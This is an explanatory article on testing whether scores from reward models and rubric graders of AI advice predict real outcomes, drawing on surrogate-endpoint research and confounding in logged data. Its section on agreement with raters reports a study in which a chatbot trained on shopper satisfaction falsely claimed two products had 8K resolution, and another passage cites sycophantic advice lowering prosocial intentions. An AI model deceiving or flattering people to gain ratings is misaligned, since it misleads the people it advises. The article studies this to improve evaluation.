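# Testing graders of AI advice against real outcomes with logged data

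## Graders of advice and the outcomes they stand in for

People ask AI systems for advice on health, work and money, and doctors and teachers ask them about their patients and pupils. The systems produce far more answers than experts could read, so developers score them with other programs, called graders. A grader takes a question and a piece of advice and returns a numerical score, S. Some graders are reward models, which are neural networks trained on human preferences. Others are general language models that apply a rubric, a written list of criteria.

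The score describes the text of the advice, but the person advised cares about a later result, such as recovering from an illness or passing a test. This result is the outcome, written Y. A developer who picks the higher-scoring advice hopes it will also do more good, but it may not. Records of past advice, linked to what happened afterwards, offer one way to test whether it does.

### From preferences or criteria to a number

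Reward models are trained on comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described how a software agent could learn its goal from a person's judgments of which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. They then trained a network to assign a number r to any prompt x and answer a, so that the preferred answer in a pair tended to get the higher number.

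The usual formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a_1)}}{e^{r(x,a_1)} + e^{r(x,a_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of other texts a labeler might have chosen, and does not correspond to a number of patients recovered or marks gained.

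*RRC* (2026) calls reward models of this sort "discriminative", as distinct from "generative" ones, which write their judgments as text.

A rubric grader can work without preference data. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Another language model, the judge, marked each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (errors to avoid) 0.9.

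Suppose the advice concerns a child with a cough, and the rubric has one criterion of each type: name the danger signs (essential), give the right dose (important), use plain words (optional), and avoid a needless antibiotic (pitfall). Advice that fails only on the dose scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, in which an error carries a negative weight and only the positive weights go into the denominator. The same four verdicts then give 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on that rating did best in their tests, but the rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

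Developers use the scores in several ways. They can have a model write N answers and show the user only the top-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. They can compare models by average score, as with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They can also train a model to produce answers that score higher. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rubric score a "proxy objective" when it is used for training, and the term also fits the other two uses.

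### Agreement with raters

Researchers mostly validate a grader by checking whether it agrees with people. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, and reward models trained on four of the groups predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so by this measure the reward models were almost as good as another labeler. In *RewardBench 2*, the grader must pick the one correct answer out of four. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best of the leading models averaged 84.1%.

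Physicians disagree often enough to limit how closely a medical grader can match their judgments. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether answers met the criteria and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.512. Zhang and colleagues used no human judgments as the reference and instead treated the majority decision of three stronger language models as correct.

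These checks are useful because a grader that cannot reproduce competent readers' judgments is probably measuring noise. But the readers saw only the text. When they call advice good, they are predicting, often without noticing, what someone will do with it and how that will turn out. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem early on when they asked labelers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs.

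If all the raters share a mistaken forecast, a grader can agree with them perfectly and its scores can still be unrelated to the outcome. A grader that agrees with raters less may also track the outcome better. For example, it might mark down long, thorough advice that raters like but a busy clinician never finishes reading.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers who could not see the products' features for themselves, using ratings the shoppers gave right after the conversation. They scored a purchase that lacked the required feature as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price. Satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, and one trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The shoppers were themselves a language model, and training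 is a harsh test because it pushes the chatbot toward flaws the ratings fail to catch. A grader may track benefit much better when no one has tuned the advice against it. Still, the experiment shows that satisfaction is not a safe substitute for benefit.

Papers on graders often report "downstream" performance, which does not measure outcomes for people such as patients or pupils. Malik and colleagues and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) use the term for how well a grader works in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues use "downstream utility" to mean a higher score from another, larger language model. When their judges chose from 40 answers, that score was on average 17.2 points higher than for a single answer. Their main finding is that a more accurate judge does not always train a better model, so even usefulness in training is separate from agreement.

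### From advice to outcome

Advice can affect an outcome through the person who receives it, but that person may ignore it. The context X is everything known about the case at the time of the advice; for a language model, it includes the full prompt. The context shapes the advice A. Uptake U is whether, and how far, the person follows the advice. Uptake affects the outcome Y, which also depends directly on the context, since a very ill patient may do badly whatever anyone advises.

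In practice, each link can fail separately. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Uptake was self-reported, and one conversation may be too little to change general well-being, but high uptake did not guarantee a benefit on the outcome measured. The trial's grader agreed with professionals' ratings 96% of the time on whether advice was safe or harmful. That figure concerns the text of the advice and would have been a poor forecast of well-being.

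Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a gap between how people rated advice and how they acted after receiving it. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, after a chat with an AI model, a chat with another participant, or no chat. They rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no chat, and the differences were not statistically significant. One reason may be that when the two kinds of advisor named a sum, they recommended nearly the same amount on average (£36.7 and £35.9). The AI wrote about eight times as many words, and the ratings seem to have depended more on how the advice was given than on what it recommended. The ratings came from the people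 advised, not from a learned grader. Because there is no right amount to give to charity, the study provides evidence about how people acted after advice, but not about whether the advice benefited them.

The score S is a side branch of this chain. A grader produces it from the context and the advice, and it has no direct effect on the patient. Computing S a year later, or doubling it in the database, would not change Y. S and Y may still be correlated, because both depend on the context and the advice. In best-of-N selection, the score determines which text the clinician sees, but it affects the patient only through that text.

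A surrogate is a measure used in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure. Medical researchers have long experience with surrogates, including the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a measure that correlates with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

### One assistant, one clinician, 14 days

In an invented example, an assistant advises a clinician about children with a cough. The clinician types in notes, the assistant replies, a grader scores the reply, and after 14 days the clinic phones the family to ask whether the child has recovered. A clinical trial in Kenya had a similar design. For simplicity, the assistant's advice is either detailed, which the grader scores 0.8, or brief, which it scores 0.5.

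Each child has two potential outcomes. Y(detailed) is what would happen if the clinician received the detailed advice, and Y(brief) is what would happen with the brief advice. The effect of the better-scored advice on that child is Y(detailed) − Y(brief). Nobody observes this difference, because the clinician receives only one of the two replies. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) frame questions about language models this way in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* and aim for the average difference over many cases, which data can sometimes reveal.

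A policy is a rule, possibly random, that produces advice for a context. The assistant is one: a model together with its prompt and settings. The policy that produced the recorded advice is the logging policy, and the probability that it gives a certain kind of advice in a certain context is the propensity. Say the assistant writes detailed advice for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. The propensity of detailed advice is then 0.9 for a severe case and 0.1 for a mild case. After 2,000 children, the log might look like this:

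| Children recovered | Detailed advice (S = 0.8) | Brief advice (S = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| All cases | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

Among both severe and mild cases, more children recovered after the detailed advice, which the grader scores higher. But the bottom row shows far fewer recoveries with that advice, so someone who reads only that row will conclude that the grader ranks the advice backwards. The reversal comes from severity, which is a confounder, a cause of the outcome that also affects which advice the clinician gets or follows. Frauen and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that send each question to one of several models. If the hard questions go to the large model, that model looks worse than it is.

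Now suppose the developer has a new assistant whose advice earns a higher average score, and wants to know whether more children would recover with it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the average outcome of one policy, called the target policy, from data recorded under another. Here the target policy is the new assistant. This is one way to test a grader, because the estimated outcome can be compared with the score.

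Logged data are attractive for this purpose because they are inexpensive: the advice is already on file, and often the outcome is too. A busy service may collect more cases in a month than a trial could recruit in years. The logs also cover real patients and real clinicians, including clinicians who skim the advice or overrule it. Because the grader's score did not affect what happened, researchers can also use a new grader to score old advice. A trial like that of Luettgau and colleagues has to recruit new participants for every new policy.

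There are two obstacles, and the first is confounding. Real logs rarely record confounders as clearly as the table, which has a separate row for severity. A clinician may see that a child is struggling to breathe and act on the advice for that reason, but never record the breathing difficulty in the notes.

The other obstacle is a lack of overlap. Overlap means that the logging policy had a real chance of giving any advice the target policy would give. If the new assistant tells the clinician to measure blood oxygen in every severe case, and the old one never did, the log contains no child whose clinician received that advice. A longer log from the old assistant would not help, because it would still contain no such child. Free text worsens the problem because two long replies are almost never identical. Frauen and colleagues list weak overlap among the open problems in evaluating text from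 logs.

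## Deciding which claim about the grader to test

People who say that a grader works may mean any of five things, and good evidence for one can be useless for another. A team that wants to show clinicians the best of four replies needs different data from a team that wants to forecast how many patients will recover under a new assistant. A team should choose its claim before it looks at the logged data, because otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever claim the data support.

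### Five claims

The easiest to check is the prediction claim: in the logs, outcomes are better where scores are higher. If π₀ is the logging policy and E is an average over the records it produced, the claim is that

$$E_{\pi_0}[Y \mid S = s] \ \text{ rises with } s$$

This claim is only about the records, not about causes. It is enough for a clinic that only wants to flag cases likely to go badly, because the clinic doesn't need to know why low scores and bad results go together.

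The effect claim is about a single case. If a clinician could receive either of two pieces of advice, a or a′, the one with the higher score would lead to the better outcome:

$$E[Y(a) - Y(a') \mid X = x] > 0 \ \text{ whenever } S(x,a) > S(x,a')$$

No real grader will be right about every pair, so researchers test whether the difference is positive on average over many cases and pairs. If severity was the only confounder among the 2,000 children with a cough, the effect claim holds for them and the prediction claim fails. The prediction claim can also hold when the effect claim fails. For example, a grader that gives 8 to every reply about a mild case and 4 to every reply about a severe one will predict recovery well, but it cannot help anyone choose between two replies about the same child.

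The ranking claim compares whole systems. Let V(π) be the average outcome if policy π advised everyone. The claim is that the system with the higher average score also has the higher average outcome:

$$E_{\pi_1}[S] > E_{\pi_2}[S] \ \Rightarrow \ V(\pi_1) > V(\pi_2)$$

Anyone who uses a benchmark such as HealthBench to pick the assistant that will do patients the most good relies on the grader ranking assistants correctly. A grader can do this even if its scores don't separate an assistant's better replies to a case from its worse ones. Suppose the better of two assistants always uses headings, the other never does, and the grader gives 8 to text with headings and 6 to text without. The grader ranks the two assistants correctly, but it gives every reply from the first an 8 and every reply from the second a 6.

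According to the selection claim, using the score improves outcomes. If π is the original system and π_S is the system that results from choosing or training by score, then

$$V(\pi_S) > V(\pi)$$

For best-of-N, π_S draws N answers from π and sends the one the grader scores highest. For training, π_S is the retrained model, which may write advice that the original model almost never wrote. Evidence from best-of-4 therefore isn't enough to tell whether training on the same score is safe.

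The level claim involves a number. A calibration f is a fitted rule that turns a score, perhaps together with the context, into an expected outcome. (Economists call a similar rule, which predicts long-term results from short-term measures, a surrogate index.) The claim is that f, fitted on old records, gives the right average for a new system π′:

$$E_{\pi'}[f(S,X)] = V(\pi')$$

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, distinguish this claim from one about ranking. If two systems have true success rates of 70% and 75%, a calibration that predicts 60% and 65% ranks them correctly but gets both rates wrong. In their benchmark of chatbot answers, a calibration fitted on one system carried over to three others but was off by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a deliberately unhelpful one. The benchmark used ratings by the model GPT-5 as outcomes, so the result shows how a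 calibration can fail but not how often it would fail with patients.

### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Developers often report a single correlation between a grader's scores and some reference, computed over all prompts and answers together. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a grader with a decent overall correlation can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from the same system, one from that model under different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each answer had a stored reference score.

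The overall correlation between the two was 0.47. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, so that only differences among the four answers remained, and the correlation fell to 0.27. When GPT-5's scores decided which answer to send, they captured 21.0% of the possible gain. This figure, which Landesberg calls recovery, is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{mean quality of the grader's picks} - \text{mean quality of random picks}}{\text{mean quality of the best answers} - \text{mean quality of random picks}}$$

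The grader found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice.

The gap has two causes. First, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the grader's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts got poor answers from every system, and the grader's scores agreed with the reference scores on those prompts. That agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Second, the grader used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the grader gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

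The mix of answers in a test also affects the grader's scores. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately bad answer, and including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, even though the grader was no better at telling the four serious answers apart. A developer who validates a grader on a mix of good and terrible advice will get an inflated figure that is a poor measure of how well the grader chooses between serious answers, which is what it will have to do in use.

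One possible remedy is to ask the grader which of two answers is better, instead of having it score each one alone. Over 7,000 pairs, this raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs included an obviously bad answer, which inflated the result. In a stricter test that compared every pair among four answers, the smaller model GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% by comparing pairs, less than the 26.2% it recovered by scoring answers singly. Rescaling the scores without changing their order left recovery almost unchanged, because answers with the same score stay tied, so calibration can support a level claim without helping a selection claim.

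The size of the problem varies by grader. Among five other models tested on a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%, but the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five. A pilot closer to ordinary best-of-N used four answers from a single model, but it had only 24 prompts. Its overall correlation was 0.70 and its recovery was 2.2%.

Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores were not outcomes. The check is also harder with real outcomes. Landesberg had a reference score for all four answers to a prompt, but a clinic's log has an outcome only for the advice that was given, so an analyst can't compute a within-case correlation directly from it. The analyst has to compare similar cases that received different advice, or persuade someone to randomise the advice.

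### What medicine learned about surrogates

In medicine, a surrogate is often a laboratory measure that shows a drug's effect sooner than deaths or heart attacks do. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measure should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on that measure is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

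To make the definition usable, Prentice set two main conditions. He wrote them for rates of events over time, but with systems in place of treatments they become

$$P(Y \mid S, \pi) = P(Y \mid S) \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$$

The equation on the left means that knowing which system wrote the advice does not improve a forecast of the outcome that already uses the score. The one on the right means that the score helps forecast the outcome. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly.

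The condition on the left is hard to meet. Prentice discussed using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in studies of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be wide enough that the cancers it leaves out carry hardly any risk of death, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer die at the same rate whether or not they had been screened.

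Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but a poor one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a grader that passes when a developer compares two prompts for one model may fail on a new model with a different style. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

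*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) collects cases in which surrogates misled doctors, and warns that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". In the best-known case, irregular heartbeats were associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from heart complications. Three drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them. A trial later compared two of the drugs with a placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack, and 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on the matching placebo.

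The record on cholesterol is more mixed. Across 50 trials, treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol correctly predicted fewer deaths for simvastatin but not for the earlier treatments as a group, which supports Prentice's point that a surrogate's validity is specific to the treatments.

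Fleming and DeMets think the most important reason for such failures is that a treatment can affect the outcome through unintended mechanisms that the surrogate doesn't reflect. Advice can do the same. For example, a thorough reply might be medically sound but take ten minutes of the clinician's time that the next patient needed. A grader's score is also a weaker surrogate than blood pressure, which is at least part of the process that damages the heart.

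### The surrogate paradox in a small example

Suppose an assistant can give three kinds of advice, and that each kind causes the success rate shown here, whatever the case.

| Kind of advice | Score | Success rate | Share of system A's advice | Share of system B's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Thorough | 8 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Polished but harmful | 9 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
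| Average score | | | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Average success | | | 75% | 64% |

In system A's logs, advice that scores 8 succeeds more often than advice that scores 6. Because the difference is causal, both the prediction claim and the effect claim hold for the advice A gives. The developer then replaces A with system B, whose average score is 1.1 points higher. Success falls from 75% to 64%, so the ranking claim is false.

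The level claim fails too. A's logs contain no advice with a score of 9, so the developer has to extrapolate. Success rose by 10 points between scores of 6 and 8, which suggests about 85% at a score of 9. The forecast for B is then 0.1 × 70 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 85, or 80.5%, which is 16.5 points too high. The error comes from the lack of overlap at a score of 9, and more logs from A would not fix it.

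Whether the selection claim holds depends on the system. If A writes two replies and sends the higher-scoring one, it sends thorough advice three times in four, and success rises from 75% to 77.5%. If B does the same, at least one of its two replies is polished and harmful 51% of the time, and success drops from 64% to about 54%. Success drops further as B writes more replies, to 42% with four, because the grader is more likely to select a harmful one.

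VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, describes this pattern, the surrogate paradox, which can arise even when surrogate and outcome are strongly and positively correlated. He shows that it requires at least one of three conditions: the treatment harms the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, something confounds the relation between surrogate and outcome, or the treatment fails to raise the surrogate in the people who would benefit from a higher value. With a grader, a route that bypasses the surrogate always exists, because advice affects people without going through the grader's score.

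The example also meets Prentice's two conditions. Advice with a score of 8 succeeds 80% of the time whether A or B wrote it, so once the score is known, the system's name doesn't improve the prediction. A and B differ in both scores and outcomes, which is all that Prentice's definition requires. The two differences can still run in opposite directions. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which defined the term "surrogate paradox", likewise shows that a measure can satisfy several formal criteria for surrogates and still give the wrong sign.

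Statisticians have begun to measure how vulnerable a study is to the surrogate paradox. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, use an old study that recorded both surrogate and outcome and a new one that recorded only the surrogate. They vary how much the relation between surrogate and outcome differs between the two studies, and estimate a distribution of possible effects on the missing outcome. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) applies a similar approach to meta-analysis, which pools several studies. The results depend on how large a difference the analyst allows, and few analysts who had seen only A's logs would allow for a fall from 80% to 30%.

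### Advice offered, seen or followed

"The effect of advice" can mean the effect of offering it (the assistant sends a reply), of seeing it (the clinician opens the reply), or of following it (the clinician does what it recommends). These are three different treatments, and the best advice under one definition may not be the best under another.

Suppose detailed advice raises a child's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points when the clinician follows it, and brief advice raises it by 8. Clinicians follow 60% of the detailed replies and 90% of the brief ones. If advice has no effect unless the clinician follows it, and the gains are the same for all children, offering detailed advice raises the chance of recovery by 6 points on average and offering brief advice raises it by 7.2. A grader that scores the detailed reply higher correctly identifies the advice that helps more when followed,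 but sending the brief reply would lead to more recoveries on average.

Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that uptake was also lower when the stakes were high in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where 60% of participants said they had followed the AI's advice for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations. Advice can also affect people who read it but don't act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice, which flatters readers or takes their side, reduced people's prosocial intentions.

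The ranking, selection and level claims should normally be about advice offered, because a developer controls what the system sends but not what the clinician does with it. The effect claim can be about any of the three, so the analyst has to say which. Someone who wants to know whether the grader gives higher scores to medically sound advice needs to estimate the effect of following the advice. This effect is the hardest to estimate, because clinicians who follow advice may differ in skill, or have easier patients, than those who ignore it. Testing the prediction claim means comparing records without defining a treatment, but the analyst must still decide whether to include replies that nobody opened.

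Leaving out unopened replies is harmless if clinicians decide whether to open a reply before they can read any of it. The content cannot then have influenced that decision, so a comparison among opened replies is as fair as one among all replies, though it estimates the effect only for cases whose clinicians opened the reply. If the screen shows the opening line in advance, a frightening first sentence may lead clinicians to open the reply only for the sickest children, and the comparison is no longer fair.

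### Which outcome, and when to measure it

Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, count the choice of outcome among the most important decisions in designing a trial, and it matters just as much in a study of logs. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe the outcomes that patients care about as direct measures of how they feel, function or survive. Many things besides the treatment affect these outcomes, so a study can expect to find a smaller effect and needs more patients. A grader may fail to predict recovery even if it predicts very well whether the clinician ordered the recommended test, which is a tempting outcome to use because it is closer to the advice.

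A short follow-up can mislead even when the measure is good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised study in which people talked over a month with AI systems that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. People with the relationship-seeking system felt more positive after a conversation, by 2.53 percentage points, but this gain faded with repeated conversations and their psychosocial health was no better. A log that recorded only mood after each conversation would have made the relationship-seeking system look better.

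Waiting longer can make results harder to interpret because, as Prentice notes, later events may reflect other treatments or other illnesses. An early result can stand in for a late one only if it meets the same condition as any other surrogate. For example, deaths in the first two years of a trial can represent all deaths if the death rate after that no longer depends on the treatment.

For children with a mild cough, a phone call on day 14 may come too late to separate good advice from bad, since about nine in ten of them recovered with either kind. A call on day 3 might separate the two better but would miss a child who relapsed in the second week. The analyst could reasonably choose either or record both, as long as they decide before anyone compares scores with results. The written definition should also cover families who never answer the phone.

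| Claim | Comparison it requires | Meaning of "advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: scores predict outcomes in the logs | Outcomes of higher-scored and lower-scored advice across the logged cases | No treatment needed, but state which records count |
| Effect: for the same case, higher-scored advice causes better outcomes | Outcomes of differently scored advice in cases that are alike in everything else that affects the outcome | Offered, seen or followed; state which |
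| Ranking: average scores order systems as average outcomes do | Average outcomes of several systems on the same kinds of case, set against their average scores | Offered |
| Selection: choosing or training by score improves outcomes | Outcomes when the score decides, against outcomes of the original system without it | Offered |
| Level: a calibrated score gives the right average for a new system | The average outcome the calibration predicts for that system, against the average its advice produces | Offered |

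## Confounding and what the logs must record

Confounding can spoil a test of any of the five claims except the prediction claim. Among the 2,000 children with a cough, it reversed the comparison between detailed and brief advice. A second invented log, with rounder numbers, shows where the error comes from. It holds 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases, and the analyst has divided the advice into high-graded and low-graded. High-graded advice went to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

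| Recovered | High-graded advice | Low-graded advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 440 of 800 (55%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All cases | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

High-graded advice helps by 5 points in both groups, but in the raw comparison it is 19 points behind. Severe cases make up 80% of the high-graded column and 20% of the low-graded one, a gap of 60 points, and a severe case is 40 points less likely to recover than a mild one. These figures account for the whole error:

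$$\text{raw difference} = \text{effect} + \text{error} = 5 + 0.60 \times (-40) = -19$$

The error from a confounder is the difference in how common it is between the two kinds of advice, multiplied by how much it changes the outcome. Even a strong cause of recovery adds no error if it is equally common under both kinds of advice.

Help aimed at people in difficulty tends to look worse than it is. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) cites remedial training for low-performing workers, who then earn less than workers who had no training. Treatments can also look better than they are. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) points out that if doctors prescribe a drug only to the patients who would benefit most, it can appear to work for everyone. The paper also describes how an observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut coronary heart disease by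 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the hormone arm of a parallel trial early because heart disease was more common in it.

### Who or what chose the advice

Because a confounder has to influence the choice of advice, the analyst should begin by asking what made that choice.

Confounding is easiest to handle when a language model sampled the advice. The model draws each piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, and has no other information about the patient. Breathing trouble that a clinician noticed but didn't type in affects recovery, but not what the model writes. If two cases have the same prompt, any difference in the quality of their advice is due to chance. This holds only if the log contains the model's entire input, including the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages and any documents the system retrieved.

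Real products can break this rule. When a clinician presses "regenerate" until a reply looks right, the choice of reply again depends on what the clinician privately knows. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even automated policies in technology firms depend on unlogged features, and that complex software often introduces its own confounding.

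In other systems, a router picks the model for each question, or the developer introduces a new model in stages. The log then holds an outcome only for the chosen model, as *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) notes, so the analyst needs to know how the model was chosen. If the router used an estimate of difficulty, the log should include that estimate. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding by a router. In a staged rollout, the most enthusiastic clinics may volunteer first, and a comparison of January with June mixes the effect of the new model with differences between winter and summer coughs. Randomizing the order in which clinics receive the model removes the first problem, and comparing clinics within the same month addresses the second.

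If a person wrote or edited the advice, that person's skill and private knowledge are both confounders. An experienced nurse may edit the assistant's draft into a reply that scores higher, and may also examine the child more carefully, so the child does better for reasons unrelated to the text. Namkoong and colleagues observe that clinicians use what they see and what patients tell them, much of which never reaches the electronic record. In their sepsis example, an undiagnosed heart condition can both complicate the illness and delay the antibiotics.

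Long conversations are harder still, because each reply is a new decision. Namkoong and colleagues show that when a hidden cause can affect every decision in a sequence, the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They get more useful results when the hidden cause affects mainly one decision, as when an expert bases the first judgment on unrecorded information and everyone then follows a standard protocol.

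### Following advice is a separate choice

Even if advice is assigned at random, the people who receive it choose whether to follow it. Advice that has no effect can therefore appear to help if clinicians follow it more often in mild cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases, 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones recover whether or not clinicians follow the advice. Clinicians follow it in 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones. So 1,060 of the 1,400 patients whose clinicians followed the advice recover (76%), compared with 340 of the other 600 (57%), a difference of 19 percentage points.

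*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) describes a real case of this kind. Observational studies linked beta carotene, a vitamin supplement, to less lung cancer, but a large trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it. The studies probably misled because people who take supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with. Students who choose to use a tutoring system may also differ from those who don't.

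An analyst can avoid the problem by grouping cases by the advice the system sent and comparing outcomes between the groups. This estimates the effect of offering the advice. Estimating the effect of following it requires a further assumption or experiment.

### Why the score needs its own care

A grader's score can predict recovery just because replies about mild cases score higher and mild cases recover more often. The analyst can remove this difference by sampling several more replies to the same prompt, grading them, and subtracting their average score from the score of the reply the system sent. The result measures how much higher or lower that reply scored than usual for the case. It averages zero for every prompt, so it cannot be higher on average for mild cases than for severe ones.

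A grader can also receive information that reveals the outcome. Developers often grade old advice months later, and the file they pass to the grader may include follow-up notes. A language model that reads "readmitted on day 5" will probably mark the advice down, and its score will then predict the outcome because the score is partly based on it. To prevent this, the analyst should use time stamps to remove everything written after the advice. A rubric also needs to be checked for outcome information if its author knew how the cases turned out.

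High-scoring replies may also be longer or more polite, and one of those features may be what helps. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) study questions such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster response. Politeness may be correlated with brevity or topic, which also affect the response. Because these other properties are in the text, an analyst can adjust for them. Pryzant and colleagues train a language model to extract whatever else in the text predicts the outcome, and they prove that without this step the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

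They also show that errors in a classifier's labels can shrink the estimated effect without changing its sign. If 10% of the "polite" labels and 10% of the "not polite" labels are wrong, and politeness has the same effect in every text, the estimate is 80% of the true effect. In a test with real Amazon reviews and simulated sales, estimates became unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.

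Whether to make these corrections depends on the claim. A developer who only picks the best of four replies from one model does not need to correct for length, even if the score predicts outcomes because it favours longer replies, since the chosen replies will be longer too. The correction matters when a developer trains a new model on the score, because training may raise the score without keeping the feature that improved outcomes. Correcting for the grader's labelling errors would overstate the benefit of selection, because the grader will make the same errors when it picks replies.

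### The fields a log needs

Most of the requirements for a log follow from these problems.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with standing instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents | The analyst cannot tell which cases looked alike to the model |
| Model version, date, and the rule that assigned the version | A change of model looks like a change of season or clinic, or the reverse |
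| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the text is | The analyst cannot tell how much of the choice was chance |
| Probability of the advice, stored when the model wrote it | The analyst has to recompute it and may get it wrong |
| All candidate replies, with their scores and the rule for choosing among them | A choice among several replies looks like a single draw |
| What the person saw, including edits and regenerated replies | The analysis credits the outcome to text that nobody read |
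| Uptake, and how the service measured it | Bad advice looks the same as ignored advice |
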